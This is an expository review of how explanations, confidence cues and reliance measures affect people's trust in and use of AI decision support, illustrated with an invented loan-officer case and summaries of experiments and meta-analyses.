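# How explanations, confidence cues and displayed state affect trust and motivated reasoning in AI decision support

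## Trust, reliance and what the interface shows

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Doctors, judges and bank staff use such systems. The screen may also show the system's reasons, how sure it is, and its record on earlier cases. Psychologists and computer scientists study how these additions affect people's judgement. An addition may change how much advice people accept, or it may help them tell good advice from bad, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

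This section uses one invented example throughout. A loan officer opens the file of a self-employed baker who wants to borrow $20,000 for a new oven. An AI system that has processed the same file estimates a 21% chance that the baker will default. The bank's guideline is to decline above 14%, so the system recommends declining, but the officer makes the final decision.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by a mistake. For the loan officer, the goal is a loan that gets repaid. Reliance is behaviour. The officer relies on the system when he follows its recommendation, especially when it differs from his own first answer. Trustworthiness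 is a property of the system and depends on how well and how consistently it performs.

Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. Lee and See acknowledge that a 1995 definition of this kind was the most widely used, but object that it confuses trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence. They prefer a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

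People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it for several reasons. Suppose the officer has little trust in the system but must clear thirty files by five o'clock, and every override requires a written memo. He follows the system's recommendation and declines the baker. A colleague trusts the system but has known the bakery for years and trusts her own judgement more, so she overrides the recommendation and approves the loan. A trust questionnaire would have predicted both decisions wrongly, and we can't tell from either decision whether the system deserves trust.

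Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have followed. Reliance is appropriate when the officer follows whichever is more likely to be right in the case at hand, the system or his own judgement. A single outcome proves little about which was more likely to be right. If the 21% estimate is accurate, about four in five applicants like the baker will still repay. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A new screen that makes officers accept more advice, correct and incorrect alike, raises reliance without changing discrimination.

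The idea that trust should match what the system can do, rather than just grow, came out of research on cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into four categories. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation. False alarms commonly cause it, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the event is. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 loan applicants would default, and a warning flag catches 80% of them but also marks 20% of the rest. The flag would be wrong for 176 of the 272 applicants it marks, so an officer could reasonably learn to ignore it. The last category, abuse, occurs when designers and managers automate without due regard for how well people can do the remaining work. A bank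 that had each officer countersign hundreds of recommendations a day would be a fair example.

Lee and See connected misuse and disuse of automation to trust. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, overtrust exceeds it and distrust falls short of it. Because a match on average is not enough, Lee and See added two measures. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function, situation or moment.

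Suppose the system gives the right recommendation for 90% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, and the bank sees equal numbers of each. An officer who expects it to be right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated overall, but he trusts it too much for self-employed applicants and too little for salaried ones. Lee and See told designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and thought a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better if people could judge it more accurately.

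The typical failures are called automation bias and complacency, which is slack monitoring of a system that usually works. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes automation bias as a tendency to favour automated recommendations over one's own judgement, even when faced with more accurate information. It produces errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats automation bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role.

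Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Romeo and Conti call over-reliance and under-reliance opposite forms of miscalibrated trust. That is not quite right, because the officer with thirty files can over-rely on a system he does not trust.

### What can go on the screen

The simplest screen shows only "21%, decline". A feature-based explanation also shows how much each item in the file raised or lowered the number, starting from the prediction for an average applicant.

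| Item in the baker's file | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Starting point: average applicant | 12% |
| Debt payments take 45% of income | +8 points |
| Two missed payments last year | +6 points |
| Nine years in business | −3 points |
| Savings of $15,000 | −2 points |
| Prediction for the baker | 21% |

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), which also uses a loan officer as an example, names LIME and SHAP as the two most popular methods for producing such a list. Both work on almost any model because they need only its inputs and predictions. They approximate the complicated model with a simple one, a sum with one term per feature.

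LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the baker's file, such as one with slightly more debt and another with one fewer missed payment, and runs each through the system. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real file. The fitted terms are the explanation, which describes how the system treats files similar to the baker's and may not hold for another applicant.

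SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Each feature receives its Shapley value, which is the amount it changes the prediction when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the features could join. For example, the baker's debt alone raises her predicted risk from 12% to 18%, her missed payments alone raise it to 16%, and the two together raise it to 26%. Debt therefore adds 6 points if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, an average of 8. Missed payments add 4 or 8, an average of 6. Her years in business and her savings subtract 3 and 2 points in any order, so her predicted risk is 12 + 8 + 6 − 3 − 2 = 21%. With many features there are too many orders to try, so in practice SHAP estimates the averages. Exact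 Shapley values and the baseline (here 12%) always add up to the prediction, while LIME's local fit only approximates it.

The sum leaves out the way debt and missed payments make each other worse in this invented system, because the table has no line for it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that an explanation built from a second, simpler model cannot be wholly faithful to the first, because a wholly faithful copy would leave no black box to explain. This standard is strict, since an approximation can still be good enough for a given purpose. They are more convincing when they insist that these explanations describe how a model works rather than how the world works. The "+8" means that debt raised the prediction, which doesn't mean that debt causes bakers to default.

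A counterfactual explanation shows the officer what would have changed the recommendation. If the baker had an ordinary level of debt, her predicted risk would be 11% and the system would recommend approval. (Her risk falls by 10 points rather than the 8 in the table because her missed payments add less to her risk when her debt is lower.) Alternatively, the screen can list past borrowers with similar files and show how each loan ended.

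If the system includes a language model, the model can write a rationale, a free-text justification such as "heavy debts and recent payment problems outweigh a long trading history". Some language models also produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the answer. The screen may show this trace in full or as a summary. A dual explanation gives arguments both for and against the answer.

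A confidence cue is any sign of how sure the system is, such as a percentage, a label, hedged wording or a highlight. The baker's 21% measures her risk rather than the quality of the estimate, so it is not quite a confidence cue. An estimate of 21% drawn from thousands of similar files deserves more weight than the same estimate drawn from six.

Displayed state is what the interface shows about the system's current activity, plan, track record or limits, apart from its reasons for a particular answer. For example, the interface might show the officer that only 60% of past recommendations on self-employed applicants were right. In 2004, Lee and See sorted the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They wanted operators to see all three, including how past performance varied with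 the situation. Most explanations of single predictions give only process information.

### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

So far the officer has only wanted to get the answer right. Now suppose the bank pays him a bonus for every loan he signs.

The standard account of what may happen next comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to reach a correct conclusion whatever it may be, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular one. A directional goal works through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories a person searches, which rules he applies and how he weighs the evidence. The officer remembers the bakeries that did well, and decides that nine years in business matters most and that two missed payments could happen to anyone. Each step looks reasonable to him, and he does not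 notice that a different bonus scheme would have led him to other memories and other rules. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier researchers.

In Kunda's account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up that conclusion if the evidence against it is strong enough. A list of reasons on the screen may therefore contain a fact that the officer cannot argue away, or it may give him material for the case he wants to make. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgements showed less bias, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence.

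Kunda uses the term motivated reasoning broadly, to include thinking driven by the goal of being accurate. Most researchers now use it only when a directional goal dominates, as *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains. This report uses the narrower sense, which is seeking, checking or weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants to be true.

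Confirmation bias can occur without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to an existing belief or expectation, usually without awareness of doing so. He recognises both motivated and unmotivated forms. In a well-known task, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test only triplets that fit, so they never learn that the rule might be any three rising numbers. They make this mistake even though they have no stake in which rule is correct. Similarly, a loan officer on a flat salary who has long believed that bakeries fail may focus on the missed payments and overlook the nine years in business.

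Seeing a number first is enough to anchor an estimate, even without a wish or belief about the answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the share. The median estimate was 25% in the group given 10 and 45% in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

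Unlike a random number, an AI's prediction usually carries information, so moving towards it is not in itself a mistake. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate weighed nearly as much in the final estimates as the experts' own first ones. Rosbach and colleagues read this as moderate anchoring, though they also note that giving independent, well-meant advice about half the weight is generally rational. The clearer error was automation bias, where an expert gave up a correct first estimate for the AI's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues put its rate at about 7%.

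In practice, wishes and beliefs are hard to distinguish because people tend to believe what they would like to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues call this observational equivalence, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. An officer who approves the baker's loan with little scrutiny may want the bonus or may think bakeries are a good risk. A study could separate these explanations by assigning the bonus by lottery, so that officers with the same beliefs differ only in what they stand to gain.

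A language model can also give its answer first and its reasons afterwards. It may produce "decline" and then a paragraph that makes declining look sensible, whether or not those reasons played any part in the prediction. This can happen without any motive, but the officer faces the same difficulty as with a colleague who decided first and found the reasons later. Even if the explanation is fluent and plausible, he may learn little from it about how the model reached its answer.

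### The hope behind explanations

Designers of explanation interfaces hope that people who see a system's reasons will catch its errors. According to Bauer and colleagues, when the officer sees only a prediction, he can compare only his number with the system's. If he also sees how the system combined the information, he can compare its logic with his own and look for where they differ. Organisations and lawmakers have other motives too, including accountability and giving applicants the chance to contest decisions. DARPA, the American defence research agency whose 2016 programme established explainable AI as a formal field, made users' trust its central objective, according to Afroogh and colleagues. Increasing trust is a different aim from helping people catch errors, and a display can do one without the other.

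At best, the explanation would give the officer a specific reason to override the system, which the bare 21% would not. He reads "two missed payments, +6 points" and remembers that the bank's own computer failure held up the baker's transfers that month, which the system could not have taken into account. He still has to use the explanation correctly. If he just subtracts the 6 points, he gets 15%, which is above the guideline, and he declines the loan. If he corrects the file and runs the system again, the prediction is 13%, because the missed payments were also making the debt look worse, and he approves the loan for her oven.

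## How over-reliance and under-reliance are measured

To know whether advice changed an answer, researchers need the answer a person would have given without it. Most experiments therefore record a person's decision both before and after they see the advice. For example, a loan officer reads a baker's file and records a decision, then sees the system's recommendation and decides again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this design.

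*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In many workplaces, people see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, so they never make an independent first decision. People may also stick to an answer they have already given, in which case the experiment underestimates how much people follow advice at work.

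### Four outcomes and two rates

In this invented example, the officer and the system disagree on 100 files. Each decision is a yes or a no, so exactly one of them is right on each file. The system is right on 60 and the officer on 40. He then either switches to the system's answer or keeps his own, so there are four possible outcomes. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed this scheme in 2023, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses it with the names below.

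| First answer | Advice | Final decision | Outcome | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 25 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance | 15 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that a user accepts when their first answer was wrong. A user who accepts it in 45 of 60 such cases scores 0.75. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a user rejects when their first answer was right. A user who rejects it in 15 of 40 such cases scores 0.375. A perfect user would score 1 on both measures. Someone who follows every recommendation scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores every recommendation scores the reverse.

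The two rates have to be read together to measure how well the officer tells right advice from wrong, because anything that makes him switch more often tends to raise the first rate and lower the second. He follows right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 62.5% of the time, so he can tell them apart, but only slightly. If he decided by tossing a coin, the two percentages would be equal on average and the two rates would add up to 1, instead of 1.125.

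Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in Britain, most with little medical knowledge, to decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data that overrepresented dengue. The researchers chose the patient cases so that each model's advice was right exactly half the time.

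With the balanced model, relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 and relative self-reliance 0.58. With the dengue-heavy model, the figures were 0.12 and 0.75. Judged by self-reliance alone, people did better with the dengue-heavy model. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed its systematic errors and fell back on their own judgement, which led them to reject good advice too. However, the two rates for this model sum to less than 1, which means participants were more likely to switch to its answer when it was wrong than when it was right. They abandoned a right answer in 25% of the cases where the advice was wrong, but took up right advice in only 12% of the cases where they needed it.

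### When the person already agrees

Both rates exclude files where the officer and the system agreed from the start. If he had already decided to decline the baker and the system also recommends declining, his final "decline" doesn't show whether he relied on the advice or never looked at it.

Many older measures include files on which the officer and the system agree from the start. If the example had another 100 such files, with both right in 80 and both wrong in 20, and the officer never changed his mind on them, his final decision would match the recommendation in 170 of 200 files. The resulting "agreement fraction" of 85% overstates his reliance, because 100 of those agreements existed before he saw any advice.

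Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments used what they call the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer that matches the system's as over-reliance, even if the person made the mistake independently. Another ten used Schemmer's rates. The officer over-relied in 45 of the 60 files with wrong advice (75%) by the traditional measure, and in 25 of 40 (62.5%) by Schemmer's. The gap is wider for under-reliance, which occurred in 15 of 140 files with right advice (11%) by the traditional measure and 15 of 60 (25%) by Schemmer's. Two published rates of over-reliance may therefore differ only because the researchers counted different cases.

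Numerical estimates need another measure, since people can move part of the way toward the advice. The weight of advice is how far a person moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If the officer puts the baker's risk at 11%, sees the system's 21% and settles on 16%, the weight is (16 − 11)/(21 − 11) = 0.5. The weight measures only how much he used the advice, so it would still be 0.5 if 11% had been the better estimate.

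### Counting the cost of misplaced reliance

Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the system alone. These people would have done better by following the system more, which suggests under-reliance. Yet most of their errors are acceptances of wrong advice, which the definition calls over-reliance.

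A person can rely on a system too little even when most of their errors come from following it. Suppose an officer and a system disagree on 100 files, the system is right on 80, and nothing in the files helps anyone guess which 80. The officer follows 90% of the recommendations, 72 of the 80 right ones and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. He gets 74 files right, and 18 of his 26 errors come from following the system. If he had followed every recommendation, he would have got 80 right.

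The contradiction arises because the definition classifies each decision by its outcome. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the system's answer, knows how often the person and the system are each right in similar cases, and must choose between the two answers. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker picks the system's answer. In the example above, that level is 100%, so an officer at 90% under-relies, which resolves the contradiction.

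The framework then measures mistakes by how much they lower the score. In the table below, *y* is the right answer, *yH* the person's first answer, *yAI* the system's answer and *a* the final decision. *S* is the scoring rule, here one point for a right answer, *E* is an average, and *v* is everything the rational decision-maker can see. The last column uses the earlier example of the officer with 100 disagreements and assumes for now that perfect discrimination is possible.

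| Quantity | Formula | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level, γ | Pr(*a* = *yAI*, given *yAI* ≠ *yH*) | 0.70 |
| Rational baseline, R₀ | max{E[S(*yH*, *y*)], E[S(*yAI*, *y*)]} | 60 |
| Rational benchmark, R | E[max{E[S(*yH*, *y*) given *v*], E[S(*yAI*, *y*) given *v*]}] | 100 |
| Value of combining the two, Δ | R − R₀ | 40 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ | best expected score at reliance level γ | 90 |
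| Actual score, B | E[S(*a*, *y*)] | 60 |
| Reliance loss | (R − Rₘ)/Δ | 0.25 |
| Discrimination loss | (Rₘ − B)/Δ | 0.75 |

The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the system (60 right) or never following it (40 right). The benchmark is the score of someone who chooses the better answer file by file. The mis-reliant benchmark is the best anyone could do while following the system as often as the officer does. He follows it in 70 files, but it is right in only 60, so even with perfect knowledge he would have to accept 10 wrong recommendations. That leaves 60 + 30 = 90 points. (Files on which he and the system agreed from the start add the same amount to every score, so they cancel out.)

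The officer scores 45 + 15 = 60, the same as if he had followed every recommendation without reading it. He over-relies because he follows the system in 70% of disagreements, and the ideal is 60%. Of the 40 points he missed, he lost 10 by following the system too often and 30 by following it in the wrong files.

A bank that saw only his self-reliance of 0.375 might decide to warn him about the system's errors. If the warning makes him more sceptical of all advice, so that he follows 65% of right advice and 52.5% of wrong advice (10 points less of each), he gets 39 + 19 = 58 files right, two fewer than before. Because the system is right more often than he is when they disagree, he loses more files by rejecting right advice than he gains by rejecting wrong advice.

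Real benchmarks are lower than 100 because the available information rarely allows perfect discrimination. Suppose the only useful clue is the type of applicant. Half the disagreements concern salaried applicants, where the system is right in 40 of 50, and half concern self-employed ones, where it is right in 20 of 50. The best policy is to follow the system for the salaried and overrule it for the self-employed. This gives 40 + 30 = 70 points at a reliance level of 50%. At the officer's level of 70%, the best possible score is 66. His reliance loss becomes (70 − 66)/10 = 0.4 and his discrimination loss (66 − 60)/10 = 0.6. The diagnosis depends heavily on how much information was available. If the files held no clue beyond the hunches he already acted on, the benchmark would be 60 and he would have lost nothing.

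Guo and colleagues cannot observe the true benchmark, so they estimate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat the recorded cases as if they were the full population. When every case is a unique text, this amounts to letting the rational decision-maker choose with hindsight. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better choice for each group, and use held-out data to check that the groups are not too fine. Explanations don't raise the benchmark, because a rational decision-maker could get the same information from the case and the system's answer.

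Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments using the upper bound, then confirmed their conclusions with the lower one. In the first experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve results, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the system more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the system's answers on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would have addressed the smaller problem.

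In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this than the participants that even the rational benchmark barely exceeded the system's score. No display could have helped participants with the system do much better than the system alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI complement each other. Participants who saw the system's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss and a similar reliance loss compared with those who saw a heatmap of influential words. This is a little surprising because the overall accuracy figure is the same for every review.

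Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. A later reanalysis found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. If these differences are real, the two-step design researchers use to measure reliance also changes reliance.

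The framework's inventors acknowledge that it requires a choice between two answers, so it does not fit an officer who settles on 16%. They also expect that, in practice, attempts to reduce one kind of loss will often affect the other.

### When there is no first answer

A bank's ordinary records contain only the recommendation and the final decision. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what one can learn from these records, given how often the system is right. When a system is right 70% of the time and a group of officers follows 70% of its recommendations, the officers' accuracy could be anywhere from 40%, if every override is a mistake, to 100%, if every override corrects an error. If they could not tell right from wrong advice, they would average 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%.

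Equal accuracy can also hide opposite patterns of reliance. In a hypothetical comparison by Schoeffer and colleagues, people start at 50% accuracy and two kinds of explanation each raise it to 60%. With one kind, they follow only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct, so they reject every wrong recommendation but also many correct ones. With the other, they follow 90%, and every override is a mistake. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would call the two explanations equally good. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation.

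If a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the system's advice, "following" the advice includes cases where they would have made the same decision anyway. The resulting figures measure agreement with the system, and reliance only loosely.

### Trust questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used questionnaire on trust in automated systems. People rate twelve statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", from 1 to 7. Researchers usually combine the answers into a single score.

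A single trust rating cannot show whether a person's trust varies with the system's reliability. An officer who knows exactly where the system fails may give it the same rating as one who has no idea. There is also no correct rating to use as a benchmark, so researchers cannot tell whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust in a system that is right three times out of four.

Ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Most of the 22 experiments in the review still collected ratings, such as those of trust, confidence, usefulness and mental effort.

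Questionnaire ratings of trust are still useful because behaviour alone doesn't reveal its cause. A bank officer who follows bad advice because he is short of time produces the same record as one who thinks the system is never wrong. More time would help the first officer, while a list of the system's past errors might help the second. The bank could use a questionnaire to find out which reason applies.

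### Influence on doctors' decisions

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review recruited novices, mostly crowdworkers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a longer list of measures to four medical studies, all with the answer-first design. It reports totals of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the descriptions of the four studies add up to 314 people: 274 judged short endoscopy videos, 21 read electrocardiograms (ECGs), 12 read knee MRI scans and 7 looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. The AI advice was right between 70% and 80% of the time.

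Two of the measures are close relatives of Schemmer's rates. Automation bias compares how often wrong advice misled a clinician who had been right (*m* cases) with how often the clinician resisted it (*r* cases). It is an odds ratio over all *N* decisions:

automation bias = [*m*/(*N* − *m*)] × [(*N* − *r*)/*r*]

Self-anchoring bias has the same form, but compares how often clinicians whose own judgment was wrong rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it. Values well above 1 indicate a problem. For the loan officer's 200 files, automation bias is 1.76 and self-anchoring bias is 0.28.

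Campagner and colleagues also try to recover something from cases of initial agreement, by asking how confident people are before and after the advice. If clinician and AI are both right and the clinician becomes more confident, they count this as appropriate reliance. They do the same if both are wrong and the clinician becomes less confident. Their appropriate reliance score is the share of all decisions that meet one of these conditions or in which the clinician took right advice or did not follow wrong advice to a wrong answer. Appropriate influence corrects that score for chance:

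appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance)/(1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

The influence index measures how much agreement with the AI rises between the first and final answers, whether or not the AI was right. It is again corrected for chance.

| Measure | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with AI | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Share of answers changed | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
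| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Decisions per error avoided | 12 | 6 | 5 | 19 |

The clinicians' final answers matched the AI's in 71% to 81% of cases, but they changed their answers in only 6% to 24%, so most of the agreement existed before the advice. Where the advice could have made a difference, under-reliance was the more common failure in the endoscopy and MRI studies. The radiologists reading MRI scans kept a wrong answer about seven times for each time they let the AI correct one, and wrong advice rarely misled them. Experimenters may be focusing on the opposite failure. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured over-reliance as such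 and only 8 measured under-reliance.

Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists overlooked good advice too often and should learn more about what the AI can do. The accuracy figures are a reason to hesitate before blaming them. Working alone, the radiologists were right 79% of the time and the AI 80%. When two judges of nearly equal accuracy disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right about half the time. A radiologist who couldn't tell which disagreements the AI was right about would therefore lose almost nothing by always keeping her own answer instead of always deferring. The measure of self-anchoring bias doesn't account for how little she had to gain. The ECG readers had more to gain from deferring, since they were right only 56% of the time and the AI was right 70% of the time.

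The appropriate reliance score also penalizes radiologists who are right and already fully confident when they see the AI agree, because their confidence cannot rise. Accurate, confident experts produce many such cases, which may help explain why the MRI study scored 0.28, about half the score expected by chance under the formula.

Campagner and colleagues criticize the framework of Guo and colleagues for covering whether people accept right advice but not whether they reject wrong advice. The criticism is fair if one looks only at the reliance level, but the framework's discrimination loss covers both.

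The influence index should be read with the other measures because it doesn't show whether advice changed answers for better or worse. Among the ECG readers, novices who saw only the AI's diagnosis had an index of 0.41 and an appropriate influence of 0.23, so the advice influenced them strongly and mostly for the better. In the X-ray study, the less confident doctors had an even higher index, 0.46, but slightly more of their changes were for the worse. Some gave up a right answer that the AI had just confirmed. With seven doctors and twelve images, that result could easily be chance. Campagner and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they present their findings mainly as a demonstration of the measures.

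## What explanations add to a bare recommendation

In dozens of experiments, some people saw only an AI's recommendation and others also saw an explanation of it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between fixed options, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, and Haag compared how often they chose correctly.

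People with explained AI did better than people with no AI by a standardised difference of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but they did better than people who had AI without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore came from the recommendation.

A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. Suppose loan officers judge 100 files each, and the number they judge correctly has a standard deviation of 10. A difference of 0.52 then means about five more correct decisions per 100 files, and 0.09 means about one more. With a difference of 0.09, a randomly chosen officer with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen officer with bare recommendations about 52.5% of the time.

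It is doubtful that explanations add even one correct decision in every hundred, though a gain of that size would be welcome at a bank with 100,000 applications a year. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers matters such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. In the 17 studies at low risk, the gain from explanations was 0.05, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14, so it could easily be zero. It was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the four at high risk. The advantage of explained AI over no AI did not rise with risk of bias and was, if anything, larger in the studies at lower risk. The data could still hide a benefit over a bare recommendation, because some of the "AI alone" groups also saw a confidence score.

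The average is small mostly because the effects themselves are small, not because large gains in some places offset large losses in others. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the average stayed at 0.10 and most of the variation beyond chance disappeared.

The type of explanation made no reliable difference either. The gain was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain for feature-based explanations differs significantly from zero, but the differences between the three types are no larger than chance would produce. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. This is plausible, but he could not test it because he had no measure of fit.

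### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies of the link between explainability and trust and found a correlation of about 0.19, with large differences between studies. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. "Weak" seems more accurate, since it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust.

The correlation of 0.19 between explanations and trust is still larger than the effect on accuracy. In an experiment where half the people saw explanations, it would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.39, four times Haag's figure for accuracy. The conversion is rough, and the correlation doesn't establish that explanations raise trust, since people who already like a system may also rate its explanations more kindly. But a company that judged its explanations by users' trust ratings could easily conclude that they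 worked when they had barely improved decisions.

### Why the gain is small

People often don't read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants hardly looked at them. They analysed the answers of 283 people recruited online, who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students from a table of grades, family background and debts, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right about 73% of the time. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text showing which facts had mattered most to the AI. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the step where they saw the AI's suggestion and gave their final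 answer.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one explanation, asking participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This figure overstates how often people ignore explanations. The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well, and they had put it in the easiest case, where participants had little reason to read the explanation because they had all already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed.

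Participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their first answer, which suggests that people generally examine advice less closely when they agree with it. A loan officer who has already decided to decline the baker's application has little reason to study why the system agrees with him, so he is unlikely to notice a mistake that he and the system share.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Texts were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The comparison between formats is less reliable because the groups shown texts and bar charts took part in a later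 round that used a different AI model.

People may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. The best evidence comes from explanations with no useful content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced the AI, and others saw one that highlighted words at random. Real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (interval 7 to 13) and random ones by 7 (3 to 10).

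The random heatmaps contained nothing that could help anyone judge a review. They most likely improved accuracy by making participants follow the AI more often, because the AI was far better than the participants at this task. Following a worse AI more often would have lowered their accuracy.

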